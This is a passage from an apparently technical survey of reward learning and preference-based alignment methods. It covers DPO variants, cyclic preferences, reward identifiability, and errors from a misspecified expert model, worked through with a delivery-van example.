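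A serious limitation of the method is that it needs more votes than people can supply, although a script can supply them. In the robot experiments, with runs of 1,000 steps and segments of 20, each update would need about 2,250 pairs with 50 votes on each, or some 11 million votes over 100 updates.

### Regret for language models

*A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* introduces RePO, which adds a correction to DPO. Suppose a language model takes a good step in a proof but gets the rest wrong. DPO's score for that step depends only on how much more likely the trained policy is to take it than the reference policy is. RePO subtracts a term for how far the model that wrote the answer departs from the best policy after that step. It estimates this term by comparing the two models' probabilities for the rest of the recorded answer.

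| Method (4-billion-parameter model) | GSM8K, school maths | MATH, competition maths | Arena-Hard, win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 87.9 | 56.7 | 44.5 |
| RePO | 90.6 | 65.5 | 60.1 |
| KTO | 90.8 | 67.4 | 63.9 |

RePO does better than DPO on all three, but so does KTO, which learns from single answers marked good or bad and has no regret term. KTO also beats RePO on the paper's three other maths tests at this size. With a 1.7-billion-parameter model, RePO wins on most of the maths tests. These results are therefore weak evidence that regret explains RePO's gain over DPO.

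In a more direct test of the idea, the researchers gave both methods 30,000 extra pairs in which a correct solution is preferred to the same solution with its ending cut off. With the smaller model, DPO's GSM8K score rose from 72.6 to 77.7, while RePO's stayed at about 80, as expected if RePO already treats unfinished solutions as worse. But DPO scored 77.3 without any extra pairs in the paper's main comparison, so much of its apparent gain may come from differences between training runs.

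### When preferences form a cycle

A reward puts every option on a single scale, so it cannot represent preferences that go round in a circle. Suppose three dispatchers rank the van's roads from best to worst as follows:

- Ana: main road, side street, market street
- Ben: side street, market street, main road
- Chloe: market street, main road, side street

Two of the three dispatchers prefer the main road to the side street, two prefer the side street to Market Street, and two prefer Market Street to the main road. The majority's preferences form a cycle, although each dispatcher's own preferences are consistent. One person can have cyclic preferences too. *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* (Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who compares a robot's movements on position, speed and stability and prefers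 whichever is better on two of the three.

*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) gives a test for whether a reward function can explain a set of preferences. Under the Bradley–Terry model with β = 1, the log-odds of each preference equal the difference between two rewards, so the log-odds around any loop must add up to zero. If A is preferred to B, B to C, and C to A, each with odds of 2 to 1, the three log-odds add up to about 2.1, so no reward function can produce these preferences under the model.

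A reward model trained on these dispatchers' answers will still give each road a score. If every pair comes up equally often, the scores will be equal. If the pair of the main road and the side street comes up twice as often as the other pairs, the main road will score highest, and a policy that maximises the reward will always take it, even though two of the three dispatchers prefer Market Street to the main road.

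One alternative is to choose a policy that no other policy beats on average. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes this as a game between two policies, each trying to produce the answer that people prefer. For the three dispatchers, the solution is to take each road a third of the time. If one option beats every other by majority, the solution is to choose it every time. Adding an exact duplicate of an option doesn't change the outcome, so this approach avoids the softmax rule's trouble with the side street's two lanes. A near-duplicate can still change the outcome. Nash learning from human feedback trains a language model towards this solution by having it compete against versions of itself. The method in *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (2026) needs no further training. It samples several answers, predicts the preference for every pair and solves the game among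 those answers only.

The result can be a policy that picks randomly between options people disagree about, which may suit writing stories better than making deliveries. The method also doesn't give developers full control over how varied the answers are. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) cites a proof that no smooth, learnable way of turning preferences into such a game can guarantee that a given target policy is the game's only solution, even when a reward fits the preferences.

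Most of this work concerns single answers or short conversations. Colaço Carr and colleagues extend it to tasks that go on indefinitely, with preferences between state-action pairs. They compare two policies by drawing one pair from each policy's visit frequencies and averaging the preference between them. They prove that, under a standard condition on the transitions, some optimal policy needs no memory of the past, and that finding one exactly takes time polynomial in the number of states and actions. This is surprising because the problem includes ordinary reward maximisation as a special case.

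For large tasks, they propose an approximate method called hedged policy iteration. In each round, it scores every action by how people would rate it, including its later effects, against the current policy's typical behaviour, and shifts the policy towards high-scoring actions. The final policy reproduces the average visit frequencies over all rounds. They compare the method with an earlier self-play method on 13 simulated robot tasks and conclude that it learns significantly faster, because its confidence interval lies above or overlaps the earlier method's in 12 of them. Overlapping intervals don't show an advantage, so the count of 12 overstates the evidence. Only two of the tasks had cyclic preferences.

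### The case for and against a separate reward model

A two-stage system for language models has to run four networks together: the policy, the reference, the reward model and a critic that estimates future reward. It also trains the policy on a learned score, which may be wrong about the new kinds of answers that training produces. DPO trains the policy directly on people's choices and needs only the policy and the reference.

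DPO gets no feedback on the answers its policy currently gives. A reward model can score any number of new answers without more human labels. DPO's policy contains an implied reward that could also score them, but *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) finds that separately trained preference models are more accurate on newly generated answers. Iterative versions of DPO therefore often bring back a preference model to label new pairs.

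*Ultra-DPO* (He, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on a public dataset of human preferences between chatbot answers. As DPO's policy moved away from the reference, it kept getting better at predicting which of two recorded answers people preferred. But its own answers, judged by how often they beat the reference's, got better and then worse. The two-stage method's answers improved throughout the run, although close to the reference they were worse than DPO's at the same distance. The paper had also predicted that errors in the reward model would hold the two-stage method back. That may have happened, but this experiment can't show it, because the method's answers never got worse.

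Their method adds a second term to DPO that scores the policy's new answers with the policy's implied reward. They report that it outperforms both approaches. But the extra term contains no new human judgement and mostly strengthens changes the policy has already made, so it depends on the implied reward being right about answers that nobody has compared.

The choice also depends on whether the reward is simpler than the policy. *DDO-RM* (2026) cites theoretical work showing that learning a reward first can take less data when the reward is easier to estimate, but notes that the proofs use stylised examples. The van's w is a single number and clearly simpler than a policy for a whole city, but a reward for good writing is much less obviously simpler than a policy that writes well.

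## What the data leave undetermined

A driver who always takes the main road shows only that w, the most extra minutes she would drive to avoid one pedestrian block, is at least 3. Suppose she also says she would rather drive 9 minutes through one block than 20 minutes through none. The short trip scores −9 − w and the long one −20, so w is at most 11. If she never makes mistakes, repeating the same trip and the same question won't narrow the range further.

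Now the van moves to a new town, where one road takes 15 minutes with no block and another takes 10 minutes with one. The second road scores higher at w = 4 (−14 against −15), but the first scores higher at w = 8 (−15 against −18). Both values fit everything the driver has shown, yet they lead to different choices of road. At the true w of 5 the two roads tie, so neither choice loses anything. But if the first road took 17 minutes, a learner that had settled on w = 8 would take it and lose 2.

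When the form of the reward is unknown, even the simplest behaviour has several explanations. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025) gives the example of an agent that moves from A to B, either because it likes B or because it dislikes A.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out how much ambiguity about the reward function remains for each common kind of data. They treat two reward functions as indistinguishable if unlimited data of that kind would look the same under both. The ambiguity is harmless for a given use if all indistinguishable reward functions give the same result.

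### Two changes that leave no trace

Potential shaping assigns a number Φ(s), the potential, to every state and changes the reward for moving from s to s′ into

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose γ is 1 and the potential is 10 on the main road and 0 elsewhere. The van gains 10 for turning into the main road and loses 10 on arriving at the customer's door. These cancel, so a main-road trip still has a return of −12, even though the new reward appears to favour the main road and penalise arrival.

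The potentials of the intermediate states cancel, so the return of an n-step run changes by γⁿΦ(end) − Φ(start). The potential is 0 wherever a task ends, so the returns of all complete runs from the same start change by the same amount, and the best policy stays the best.

The optimal advantage is a potential-based shaped reward. Setting Φ = V\* and averaging over the next state gives Q\*(s, a) − V\*(s), which is A\*(s, a). A learner that recovers the optimal advantage instead of the reward has therefore found one of many functions that explain the behaviour equally well.

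The other change applies when the reward depends on the next state as well as on the current state and action, as it does for Skalse and colleagues. Suppose the van's turn into Market Street succeeds nine times in ten, and a parked lorry blocks it the tenth time. A reward of −1 in both cases has the same average as 0 for success and −10 for getting stuck. Action values depend only on the average reward, so every policy's value stays the same. The researchers call this change S′-redistribution, after the symbol for the next state.

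For an expert who follows the soft version of optimal behaviour from maximum entropy methods, Shehab and colleagues write every fitting reward in one formula. With β = 1, it is

R(s, a) = log π(a | s) + ν(s) − γ × the average of ν(s′) over the possible next states

ν can be any function of the state, and each choice gives a reward that reproduces the policy π exactly. To pick one, researchers assume, for example, that the reward changes as rarely as possible over time or uses as few features as possible. These assumptions may be reasonable, but they come from the researcher, not the expert.

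### What each kind of data determines

The table summarises the main results of Skalse and colleagues for unlimited data from a single environment. In every row, the data also do not determine the reward for steps that can never happen.

| Data | What stays open | Enough to find the best policy in the same environment? |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal expert | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal | Yes |
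| Softmax expert | Potential shaping and redistribution | Yes |
| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | Potential shaping that changes every return by the same amount | Yes |
| Noisy comparisons of segments of any length | Nothing | Yes |
| Comparisons without mistakes | At least the overall scale, and sometimes much more | Not always |

An optimal expert's behaviour shows which actions are best but not how much worse the others are. Without the van's formula, the side street and market street could have advantages of −2 and −6, or of −600 and −0.01. The result also assumes that an expert with several equally good actions sometimes takes each of them. Without that assumption, a reward of zero everywhere would also fit her behaviour. If the learner has only her trajectories, the reward in places she never visits can be anything that doesn't make leaving her route worthwhile.

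A softmax expert reveals more because she makes worse mistakes less often. If she takes the three roads with probabilities 0.88, 0.12 and 0.002, a learner that knows β can recover the losses of 2 and 6 from the logarithms of the ratios of these probabilities. A learner that doesn't know β can't recover the overall scale of the losses, but the scale doesn't affect which policy is best.

Noisy comparisons of segments determine the reward most fully, but only because Skalse and colleagues allow segments of any length, including empty ones with a return of 0. With β = 1, a judge prefers one minute of clear road to an empty segment 27% of the time, so the log-odds are −1, equal to the reward for that minute. Few people could make sense of such a comparison, so this result describes the information in an idealised dataset that nobody is likely to collect.

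A judge who never makes mistakes would prefer the main road to the side street every time, whether w is 4 or 400. Her answers can reveal the size of a difference only through ties. If she is exactly indifferent between 12 minutes with no block and 7 minutes with one, w must be 5. Skalse and colleagues construct one task in which a tie determines everything about the rewards except their overall scale, and another in which the answers reveal only the order of the rewards and which of them are zero.

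Under the Bradley–Terry model, a judge's error rate depends on the gap between the options, so we can estimate the size of the gap from how often she errs. Many other kinds of noise don't have this property. If a judge gives the wrong answer 10% of the time however large the gap is, we can learn only the order of the options from her answers.

### When ambiguity is harmless

A learner that only needs the best policy for its training environment can ignore most of this ambiguity, as the last column of the table shows. According to Skalse and Abate, demonstrations from a softmax expert determine how every policy ranks against every other, while those from an optimal expert determine only which policies are best (except in a trivial task with one state and two actions). The full ranking matters because reinforcement learning often stops short of the best policy. If training ends at the second-best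 road, a learner with advantages of −600 and −0.01 will choose market street even though the side street is better.

For demonstrations, the guarantees disappear when the environment changes. Skalse and colleagues prove that if an action's transition probabilities change at all, some reward fits all the expert's behaviour in the original environment but gives the action any average reward you like in the new one. The proof only has to solve two equations. Suppose the turn into market street succeeds 90% of the time in the old town and 80% in the new one. Let x be the reward for success and y the reward for getting stuck. To match the old data while making the turn look worth 100 in the new town, they must satisfy

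0.9x + 0.1y = −1 and 0.8x + 0.2y = 100

The solution is x = −102 and y = 908. A reward of 908 for getting stuck behind a lorry is absurd, but it fits behaviour in the old town perfectly, so only a learner's preference for small rewards would rule it out. Noisy comparisons of segments of any length avoid this problem because they determine the reward for every step that can happen in the old town.

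Making the reward depend only on the current state and action removes redistribution, but it assumes that the outcome of a step doesn't matter for its own sake. It also makes potential shaping more dangerous. Shaping is harmless in a new environment if the reward also depends on the next state. Once the learner averages over next states, each action's reward includes the potential of the states it led to in the old environment. That reward is wrong if the action later leads somewhere else, for example because a new one-way system changes where a side street goes.

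Changing the discount factor causes a similar problem. If the learner inferred a reward under γ = 0.9 but the agent will use 0.95, the potentials no longer cancel, and each visit to a state with potential Φ leaves behind (0.9 − 0.95)Φ. For a potential of 1,000, this is a penalty of 50, unrelated to what the expert wants. Skalse and Abate prove that any change in the discount factor removes the guarantee for demonstrations, unless the agent's actions don't affect where it goes.

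### Regret and partial return

Comparisons of segments also depend on what the judge is scoring. Knox and colleagues call a preference model identifiable if unlimited answers about every pair of segments of equal length determine the set of optimal policies. They prove that regret, which measures how far a segment's actions fall short of the best ones, has this property:

1. A segment has zero regret exactly when all its actions are optimal, and positive regret otherwise.
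2. The segments at the top of the judge's ranking are therefore the ones that consist entirely of optimal actions.
3. A fitted reward that reproduces all the answers produces the same ranking, so it puts the same segments at the top.
4. Every optimal action appears in some top segment, so the fitted reward and the true one have the same optimal actions and the same optimal policies.

The proof requires the judge to prefer the segment with lower regret more than half the time. The judge's choices don't have to follow the Bradley–Terry formula or include any mistakes, and the learner doesn't have to know the discount factor. But the proof also assumes that the judge can recognise optimal actions.

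Comparisons of partial return, the sum of the rewards within a segment, can leave the best policy undetermined. In one of Knox and colleagues' examples, a safe action earns 0, while a gamble wins a prize half the time and loses 10 otherwise. If the prize is 11, the gamble earns 0.5 on average and is the better choice. If the prize is 9, it averages −0.5 and the safe action is better. With either prize, a judge who compares partial returns without mistakes ranks winning above playing safe and playing safe above losing, so her answers can't be used to determine whether to gamble. A judge who compares regret ranks the gamble above the safe action when the prize is 11, even if it loses, and below it when the prize is 9, even if it wins.

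Comparisons of short segments can fail to show which policy is better, even in a deterministic environment. Suppose ending a task immediately gives a reward of −10, while carrying on takes two more steps. If each step gives −4, carrying on is better, with a total of −8. If each gives −6, the total is −12 and ending is better. A judge who sees only one step at a time prefers carrying on in both cases, because −4 and −6 are both higher than −10. The same construction works for any fixed segment length.

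Both of these failures occur only when the judge makes no mistakes, but adding a constant to every reward causes problems with noisy judges too. If both segments have L steps, adding c to the reward for every step raises both partial returns by cL and leaves the difference between them unchanged, but it may change the best policy. For example, adding 2 to the van's reward for every minute turns −1 into +1. The main road's return becomes 12 and the side street's becomes 4, but the van would earn the most by never arriving. Knox and colleagues suggest that this partly explains why researchers often force every run of a task to have the same length, which makes the constant harmless. Skalse and colleagues' strongest result avoids the problem because its comparisons include segments of different lengths.

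Preference comparisons can also leave the discount factor undetermined. When segments are one step long, the partial return is a single reward, so no discounting is involved. Knox and colleagues point out that several well-known projects that fine-tuned language models on preferences used one-step segments, so the developers had to choose the discount factor themselves.

If people's judgements follow regret, it is the better basis for identifying the best policy in a fixed environment, but it doesn't solve the problem of identifying the best policy in a new one. Skalse and colleagues show that the optimal advantage, which determines regret, determines the reward only up to potential shaping and redistribution, as softmax demonstrations do.

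### From unlimited data to five questions

Proofs that assume unlimited data show what a learner could eventually find out, but not how long it would take. Under the Bradley–Terry model, for example, noisy answers about partial return can distinguish a prize of 11 from one of 9. With β = 1, the judge wrongly prefers the safe outcome about once in 60,000 answers if the prize is 11 and about once in 8,000 if it is 9, so the learner would need tens of thousands of answers to this one question to tell them apart. With β = 0.1, the judge prefers the prize 75% of the time if it is 11 and 71% if it is 9, and about a thousand answers would usually be enough.

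The proofs also assume that the learner's model of how the data were generated is exactly right, which Skalse and colleagues consider unlikely in practice.

In a July 2026 study, Larian and colleagues found that the most informative type of feedback depended on the amount of data. They used a small gridworld with two features and measured how much of the space of possible weights remained after each type of feedback. With five queries of each type, demonstrations left the smallest region, but comparisons had nearly caught up after 15 to 20 queries. With unlimited queries, comparisons left the smallest region, followed by corrections, demonstrations and emergency stops.

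Demonstrations give more information at first because they contain a decision at every step, while a comparison gives a single inequality. But a perfect expert's demonstrations never show how she ranks the options she rejects. Comparing the 20-minute road with the side street gave an upper limit of 11, which no number of her trips could provide, even with the 20-minute road available.

Larian and colleagues' proof uses the same idea. Every inequality that comes from a demonstration could also come from some possible comparison, so comparisons can't leave more ambiguity than demonstrations. The proof also assumes that at least one comparison adds something new, in which case comparisons leave strictly less ambiguity. This assumption doesn't always hold. For example, ranking the side street above Market Street shows only that w is at least 1, which the driver's trips already imply.

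The proof also assumes that the expert's trajectory is better than every other trajectory from the same start. This is safe only when actions have deterministic outcomes, as in the experiments. In the gamble from Knox and colleagues, an expert's choice to gamble reveals that the prize is at least 10, which error-free comparisons of outcomes could not reveal. Demonstrations can therefore contain information that comparisons lack when outcomes depend on chance.

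Comparing the two methods by number of queries also favours demonstrations, since performing a whole task usually takes longer than choosing between two clips. The finding for small budgets shows that a demonstration gives more information than a comparison, but not that it gives more per minute of a person's time.

### Several imperfect experts

If no expert is perfect, the learner can still narrow the range by combining people with different weaknesses. Kim and colleagues published a method for this in May 2026. Each demonstrator k has visit frequencies d_k and a stated limit ε_k on how much return she loses compared with the best policy. The feasible reward set contains every reward function R for which

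(the best achievable return under R) − (demonstrator k's return under R) ≤ ε_k for every k

Here returns are multiplied by 1 − γ, and the rewards are non-negative and sum to 1, which fixes the scale of the limits. All the conditions are linear, so a linear programme can search the set.

Suppose a hurried driver always takes the side street, and a cautious driver always takes an empty lane that needs 14 minutes. Each is known to lose at most 2 minutes' worth of return compared with the best road. As in the earlier example of a driver who always takes the side street, the hurried driver's limit requires w to be at most 5. The cautious driver's limit requires w to be at least 3, because below that the side street would beat the lane by more than 2 minutes' worth. For every w from 3 to 5, the main road is the best choice or ties for it, so the learner can identify it as the best road even though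 neither driver took it.

Kim and colleagues prove that this works in general if, for every seriously wrong reward, some demonstrator is already close to her limit and would exceed it if that reward were true.

They also give a simple condition under which a new demonstrator shrinks the set. Let Z be the number of state–action pairs that earlier demonstrators visited, and let α be the share of the new demonstrator's visits that fall outside those pairs. Under a reward spread evenly over the Z old pairs, all the earlier demonstrators look optimal, but the new one loses α/Z. If her stated limit on this loss is lower than α/Z, the learner can discard this reward. With Z = 100 and α = 0.2, her limit would have to be below 0.002. This is less strict than it sounds, because individual rewards are also tiny on this scale.

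In a test on a 20 by 20 grid with 20 portals, each demonstrator knew how to use only one portal. The error was how much return the truly best policy seemed to lose under the learned reward. The feasible set method reduced this error from 0.389 with one demonstrator to 0.043 with 20. A maximum entropy method reduced it only from 0.564 to 0.550, because it fitted the pooled behaviour of demonstrators who mostly ignored the portals. In a similar test with a language model, five demonstrators each knew one of five arithmetic tools. The learned score was higher for the correct answer than for a nearly correct one 64% of the time with one demonstrator and 75% with all five.

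Someone has to set the limits this method uses. If the cautious driver's limit is 4 instead of 2, w can be as low as 1, and the learner can no longer determine whether the main road or the side street is best. If her limit is 1, no value of w fits. Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose limits and tightening them while checking performance on separate data. The set also contains constant rewards, which they exclude by choosing the reward that best separates the demonstrators from a policy known to be poor, such as acting at random.

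### Several environments

Adding a different kind of data helps if it rules out rewards that the first kind allows, as the comparison with the 20-minute road did. But Skalse and colleagues find that most kinds of data leave similar ambiguity about the reward when it all comes from one environment, and they suggest collecting data from several environments.

Feedback from a single environment may not be enough to determine the reward. If every road in a town passes exactly one pedestrian block, all choices there depend only on minutes, and no demonstration, comparison or correction can reveal w. More generally, Larian and colleagues prove for linear rewards that if a second environment allows a trade-off between features that the first doesn't, some wrong reward fits all possible feedback from the first but fails in the second.

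Another method first picks the most informative environments and then picks questions within them. In tests on gridworld layouts that the method hadn't used, its policies performed as well as the best ones for every kind of feedback. Policies learned from the same number of random questions did substantially worse. The random questions came from slightly more layouts, so the advantage came from choosing well and not from variety alone. However, the teacher in these tests knew the true reward, which a real learner doesn't know.

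*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, November 2026) lets the learner choose without that knowledge. It builds on earlier proofs that two environments can be enough if they differ sufficiently. When rewards depend only on the state and action, a reward change that is undetectable in one town is potential shaping based on where that town's roads lead. To be undetectable in a second town as well, the change must also fit that town's roads. If the two sets of roads differ enough, the only change that fits both is adding the same constant to every reward.

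After each demonstration, the learner estimates which parts of the reward are still uncertain and asks the expert to perform in the environment that would reveal the most about them. Villin and colleagues prove that, after an initial phase of trying each environment in turn, the worst loss across the available environments shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. In other environments, there is an additional error that more demonstrations can't reduce, because it comes from parts of the reward that none of the available environments reveal.

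This was tested on small random environments with 20 states. The table shows the worst loss, multiplied by 100, across 1,000 new environments after 100 demonstrations. In one collection of training environments, all pairs differed to a similar degree, while the other collection included some near-duplicates and some very unusual environments.

| Method | Similar differences | Uneven differences |
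|---|---|---|
| Learner chooses the environments | 2.9 | 12.6 |
| Each environment in turn | 3.2 | 19.6 |
| Reward learned in one environment | 18.2 | 24.4 |
| Policy cloned in one environment | 15.1 | 20.0 |

Most of the gain in the first column comes from using several environments, and choosing them carefully matters mainly when they are uneven. In the last two rows, a reward learned in a single environment did worse in new ones than a policy that copied the expert, which casts doubt on the usual reason for learning a reward. However, these environments were random, and only the effects of actions changed while the expert's goal stayed the same. On a road map, where the destination changes with every trip, a cloned policy would be at a much greater disadvantage.

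In a further test with 100 mazes, the learner that chose its mazes did as well after 20 demonstrations as one that took the mazes in turn did after 100. The first learner skipped the initial phase, so the proof doesn't cover it. The version with the initial phase caught up after about 60 demonstrations.

The learner often chose mazes in which walls blocked every goal. The expert in these experiments acts more randomly when its choices matter less, so in an open maze with no reachable goal it wandered evenly in all directions. From this, the learner inferred that all the ordinary squares were worth the same.

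## What follows when the model of the expert is wrong

If the learner has a wrong model of how the expert makes choices, it may rule out the true reward, and more data can make it more confident in a wrong answer. Ambiguity alone leaves the learner with a range of possible rewards that still includes the true one.

Suppose the learner assumes that the van's driver always picks the best of the three roads, knows how long and crowded each one is, and cares only about minutes and pedestrian blocks. In each row of the table, one of these assumptions is false.

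| Error about | What really happened | What the trip supports | What the learner concludes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rationality | She took the main road out of habit | Any w | w is at least 3 |
| Options | The side street was closed, so she took the main road | w is at least 2 | w is at least 3 |
| Knowledge | She took market street, believing it had no pedestrian blocks | Any w | w is at most 1 |
| Form of the reward | She took the main road, which has a view worth 2 minutes to her | w is at least 1 | w is at least 3 |

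### Options the expert did not have

With the side street closed, the main road only needs a return at least as high as market street's, which requires −12 ≥ −8 − 2w, or w ≥ 2. The learner also compares the main road with the side street, which raises its lower bound on w to 3. Suppose the true w is 2.5, and the van later has to choose between a 15.5-minute road with no block and a 10-minute road with two. The true returns are −15.5 and −15, so the faster road is better. At w = 3 the faster road's return would be −16, so the learner takes the slower road. It makes the same mistake at any higher estimate of w.

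If the side street is permanently closed but the learner always assumes it is open, more trips won't correct its estimate of w. A driver who follows the softmax rule with β = 1 takes the main road 73% of the time and market street 27%, and from these choices the learner's estimate settles at about 3.2.

The opposite error, leaving out a road that the driver could have taken but didn't, is safer because the learner loses some evidence but draws no false conclusion. This also holds under the softmax rule, because the odds between two roads don't depend on the others. If it is unclear whether a road was open, the learner can therefore leave it out, although a trip with no known alternatives provides no information. Skalse and Abate cite work by Freedman and colleagues (2020) showing that errors about which options were available can be catastrophic.

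### Errors about rationality that do no harm

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) determined exactly which errors the three standard models of an expert can tolerate. In their framework, the learner assumes one rule linking rewards to behaviour, while the expert follows another. With unlimited data, the learner picks a reward that would produce the observed behaviour under its own rule. The learner's rule tolerates the expert's if every reward that could be picked this way has the same best policies as the true reward. A stricter test requires each of these rewards to rank all policies in the same order as the true reward.

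| Model the learner assumes | When it still finds the right best policies | When it still ranks all policies correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | Never | Never |
| Softmax over optimal action values | When the expert takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often | When only β is wrong |
| Maximum causal entropy | When her behaviour fits the model for some reward with the right best policies | When only the weight on randomness is wrong |

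These conditions are both necessary and sufficient. The optimal model doesn't allow for mistakes, because it treats every action the expert takes as a best action. If a driver with w = 5 takes the side street one day in ten by mistake, the learner has to conclude that the two roads are equally good, and so that w = 3.

A learner that assumes the softmax model is much less sensitive to errors in its model of the expert. Suppose a driver takes the main road 50% of the time, Market Street 40% and the side street 10%. If the learner can give each road any reward, it will wrongly rate Market Street almost as highly as the main road, but will still rank the main road first. If habit leads the driver to take the side street most often, the learner will rank that first instead.

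An expert who maximises causal entropy can also mislead a softmax learner, because she values having alternatives. Suppose one turn leads to a single road with a return of −12, and another leads to a junction with three roads, each with a return of −12.5. The three choices add log 3, or about 1.1, to the soft value of the second turn, so she takes it 65% of the time and the softmax learner concludes that it is better.

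An error in β is harmless only if the learner can rescale the reward to compensate. If a designer fixes the penalty per minute at 1, and the learner assumes β is 1 when it is actually 0.5, the learner will estimate w at about 3.8 instead of 5.

### Small errors, wrong discount factors and wrong maps

A model of an expert is never exactly right, so it matters whether a nearly right model is good enough. Skalse and Abate measure the distance between rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, where a reward and its opposite are 1 apart. They prove that a small error in the model of the expert's behaviour guarantees a small error in the inferred reward if and only if very different rewards always produce clearly different behaviour. No model in which behaviour changes continuously with the reward meets this condition.

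The reason is that experts with weak preferences behave almost alike, even when those preferences are opposite. With β = 1, a driver whose reward for the main road is 0.01 higher than for the only alternative takes the main road 50.25% of the time. A driver with the opposite preference takes it 49.75% of the time, so a change of half a percentage point reverses the inferred preference. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that their proof depends on rewards close to zero and suggest excluding them. The result therefore gives little reason to worry when the expert has strong preferences.

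The later paper also proves that any error in the discount factor or the transition probabilities, however small, can leave the learned reward at a distance of about 0.5 from the true one, which means that the two are almost unrelated. The 2023 paper had presumed that slightly wrong values would lead to similar best policies. The result also covers an expert with false beliefs about her environment, because she acts on one set of transition probabilities while the learner explains her choices with another.

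The proof relies on changes to the reward that don't affect behaviour, such as the reward of 908 for getting stuck behind a lorry. A learner that prefers small rewards would avoid such extremes, but it could still infer the wrong reward. Suppose an expert with a discount factor of 0.9 takes a reward of 10 now over 12 in two steps, because 12 × 0.81 is about 9.7. A learner that assumes a discount factor of 0.95 will wrongly conclude that the later reward is at most 10 / 0.9025, or about 11.1. Restricting the reward can remove the problem. For example, if only one kind of step earns a reward, the discount factor doesn't affect which policy is best.

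### Inferring rationality and reward together

A learner could try to infer how rational the expert is from the same behaviour that it uses to infer her reward. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents*, argue that a preference for simple explanations isn't enough to make this work. An explanation here has two parts, a reward and a planner, which is a rule that turns rewards into behaviour. A driver who always takes the main road could have any of these explanations:

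- She dislikes delay and crowds, and picks the road with the highest return.
- She likes delay and crowds, and picks the road with the lowest return.
- She has no preferences, and her planner takes the main road whatever the reward is.

All three explanations predict the same behaviour, so observing more trips can't show which is right. Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't favour the sensible one either. Reversing the sign of both the reward and the planner adds almost nothing to an explanation's length. The explanation without preferences only has to describe her behaviour. Any other explanation must also contain enough information to predict it, so it can't be much shorter than that description. Real people's biases are complicated, so the true explanation may well be longer. Yet a van that maximised the reversed reward would take Market Street, and one with no preferences would have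 no reason to choose any road.

The argument shows that the learner needs another source of information, not that the inference is impossible. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) separates learning how a person chooses from learning what she wants. One way to learn how she chooses is to observe her in tasks where the reward is already known. If a dispatcher tells the driver exactly how he will score her trips and she takes the best road 88% of the time, the learner can estimate β. It can then use that estimate on days when she follows her own priorities, provided she makes the same kinds of mistake. According to Skalse and Abate, Shah and colleagues concluded that learning the two parts separately has significant practical difficulties.

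Other researchers add assumptions about people, which can rule out the reversed explanation from the start. Evans and colleagues (2016) model people who discount hyperbolically, meaning that the value of a reward falls quickly at first and then more slowly with delay. For example, someone might value a reward x after t days at x / (1 + t). She takes 10 today over 15 tomorrow, because the 15 is worth only 7.5 to her. But she prefers 15 in eleven days to 10 in ten days, because those are worth 1.25 and 0.91. No single discount factor explains both choices. Singh and colleagues (2018) allow for people's attitudes to risk.

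Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) tested many models from behavioural psychology. Skalse and Abate report that in these experiments a wrong model could cause large errors in the inferred reward, but making the model more accurate reduced the errors. This is some evidence that the worst cases in the proofs are not typical.

### When the learner uses an advantage as a reward

Learning from comparisons also requires a correct assumption about what the judge is scoring. If the judge's answers follow regret but the learner models them as following partial return, the fitted "reward" is an estimate of the optimal advantage. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) studied the consequences in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*.

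Using an exact advantage as the reward causes no problems in the same environment. The best possible return from any state is then zero, so the agent can pick the action with the highest advantage, whatever the discount factor.

A fitted advantage is approximate and, like any score fitted to segments of equal length, may be off by a constant. Suppose the van can drive round the block in four minutes, for a total advantage of −4. If the score for every minute is 1.5 too high, the loop's total becomes 2, and the van gets the highest score by circling forever. If the scores are too low, the agent will end the task as soon as possible, even when carrying on would be better.

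Knox and colleagues tested how often this matters in 1,080 runs on small gridworlds, using a script that answered based on regret. They compared an agent that used the fitted score as a reward with one that took the highest-scoring action. The two performed differently in only 75 runs. In 73 of these, the highest total score of any loop correctly predicted which agent would do better. Including segments that continue past the end of the task, with a reward of zero, brought the best score in each state closer to zero but did not remove the error.

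The mistake is therefore often harmless, which may explain why methods based on partial return work well even when people don't judge by partial return. But taking the highest-scoring action directly is simpler and avoids the problem with loops.

Knox and colleagues apply the same reasoning to chatbots. Developers who train on comparisons of single replies often treat each reply as a separate task, which amounts to using a discount factor of zero even though the conversation continues. This is hard to justify if the learned score is a reward. But if people compare replies by regret, the score is an advantage that already accounts for the rest of the conversation, so picking the highest-scoring reply each time is correct.

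### When the learner treats a means as an end

A learned score that includes value, the reward a person expects later, can do much more damage. Marklund and colleagues prove this for a task with three states. In the van example, the van waits at the depot for an order, which arrives with probability 1/15 each minute. It then spends a minute loading, for a reward of −1, and a minute delivering, for a reward of 20, before returning to the depot. Taking every order gives an average reward of 1.12 per minute. Loading forever gives −1 per minute, the worst possible result.

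Loading has a low reward but a high value, because a delivery comes next. Its value is 16.8 higher than the value of waiting. Suppose the learned score is 85% reward and 15% value. If waiting scores zero, loading scores 1.67 and delivering scores 19.8. Taking every order then averages 1.26 per minute, but loading forever earns 1.67, so the van never delivers anything. With these numbers, any share of value above about 13% has this effect. Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed share, however small, is enough if deliveries earn enough and orders are rare enough.

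An advantage score would not cause this, because each extra minute of loading has an advantage of −2.12. The minute loses 1 and forgoes the average of 1.12.

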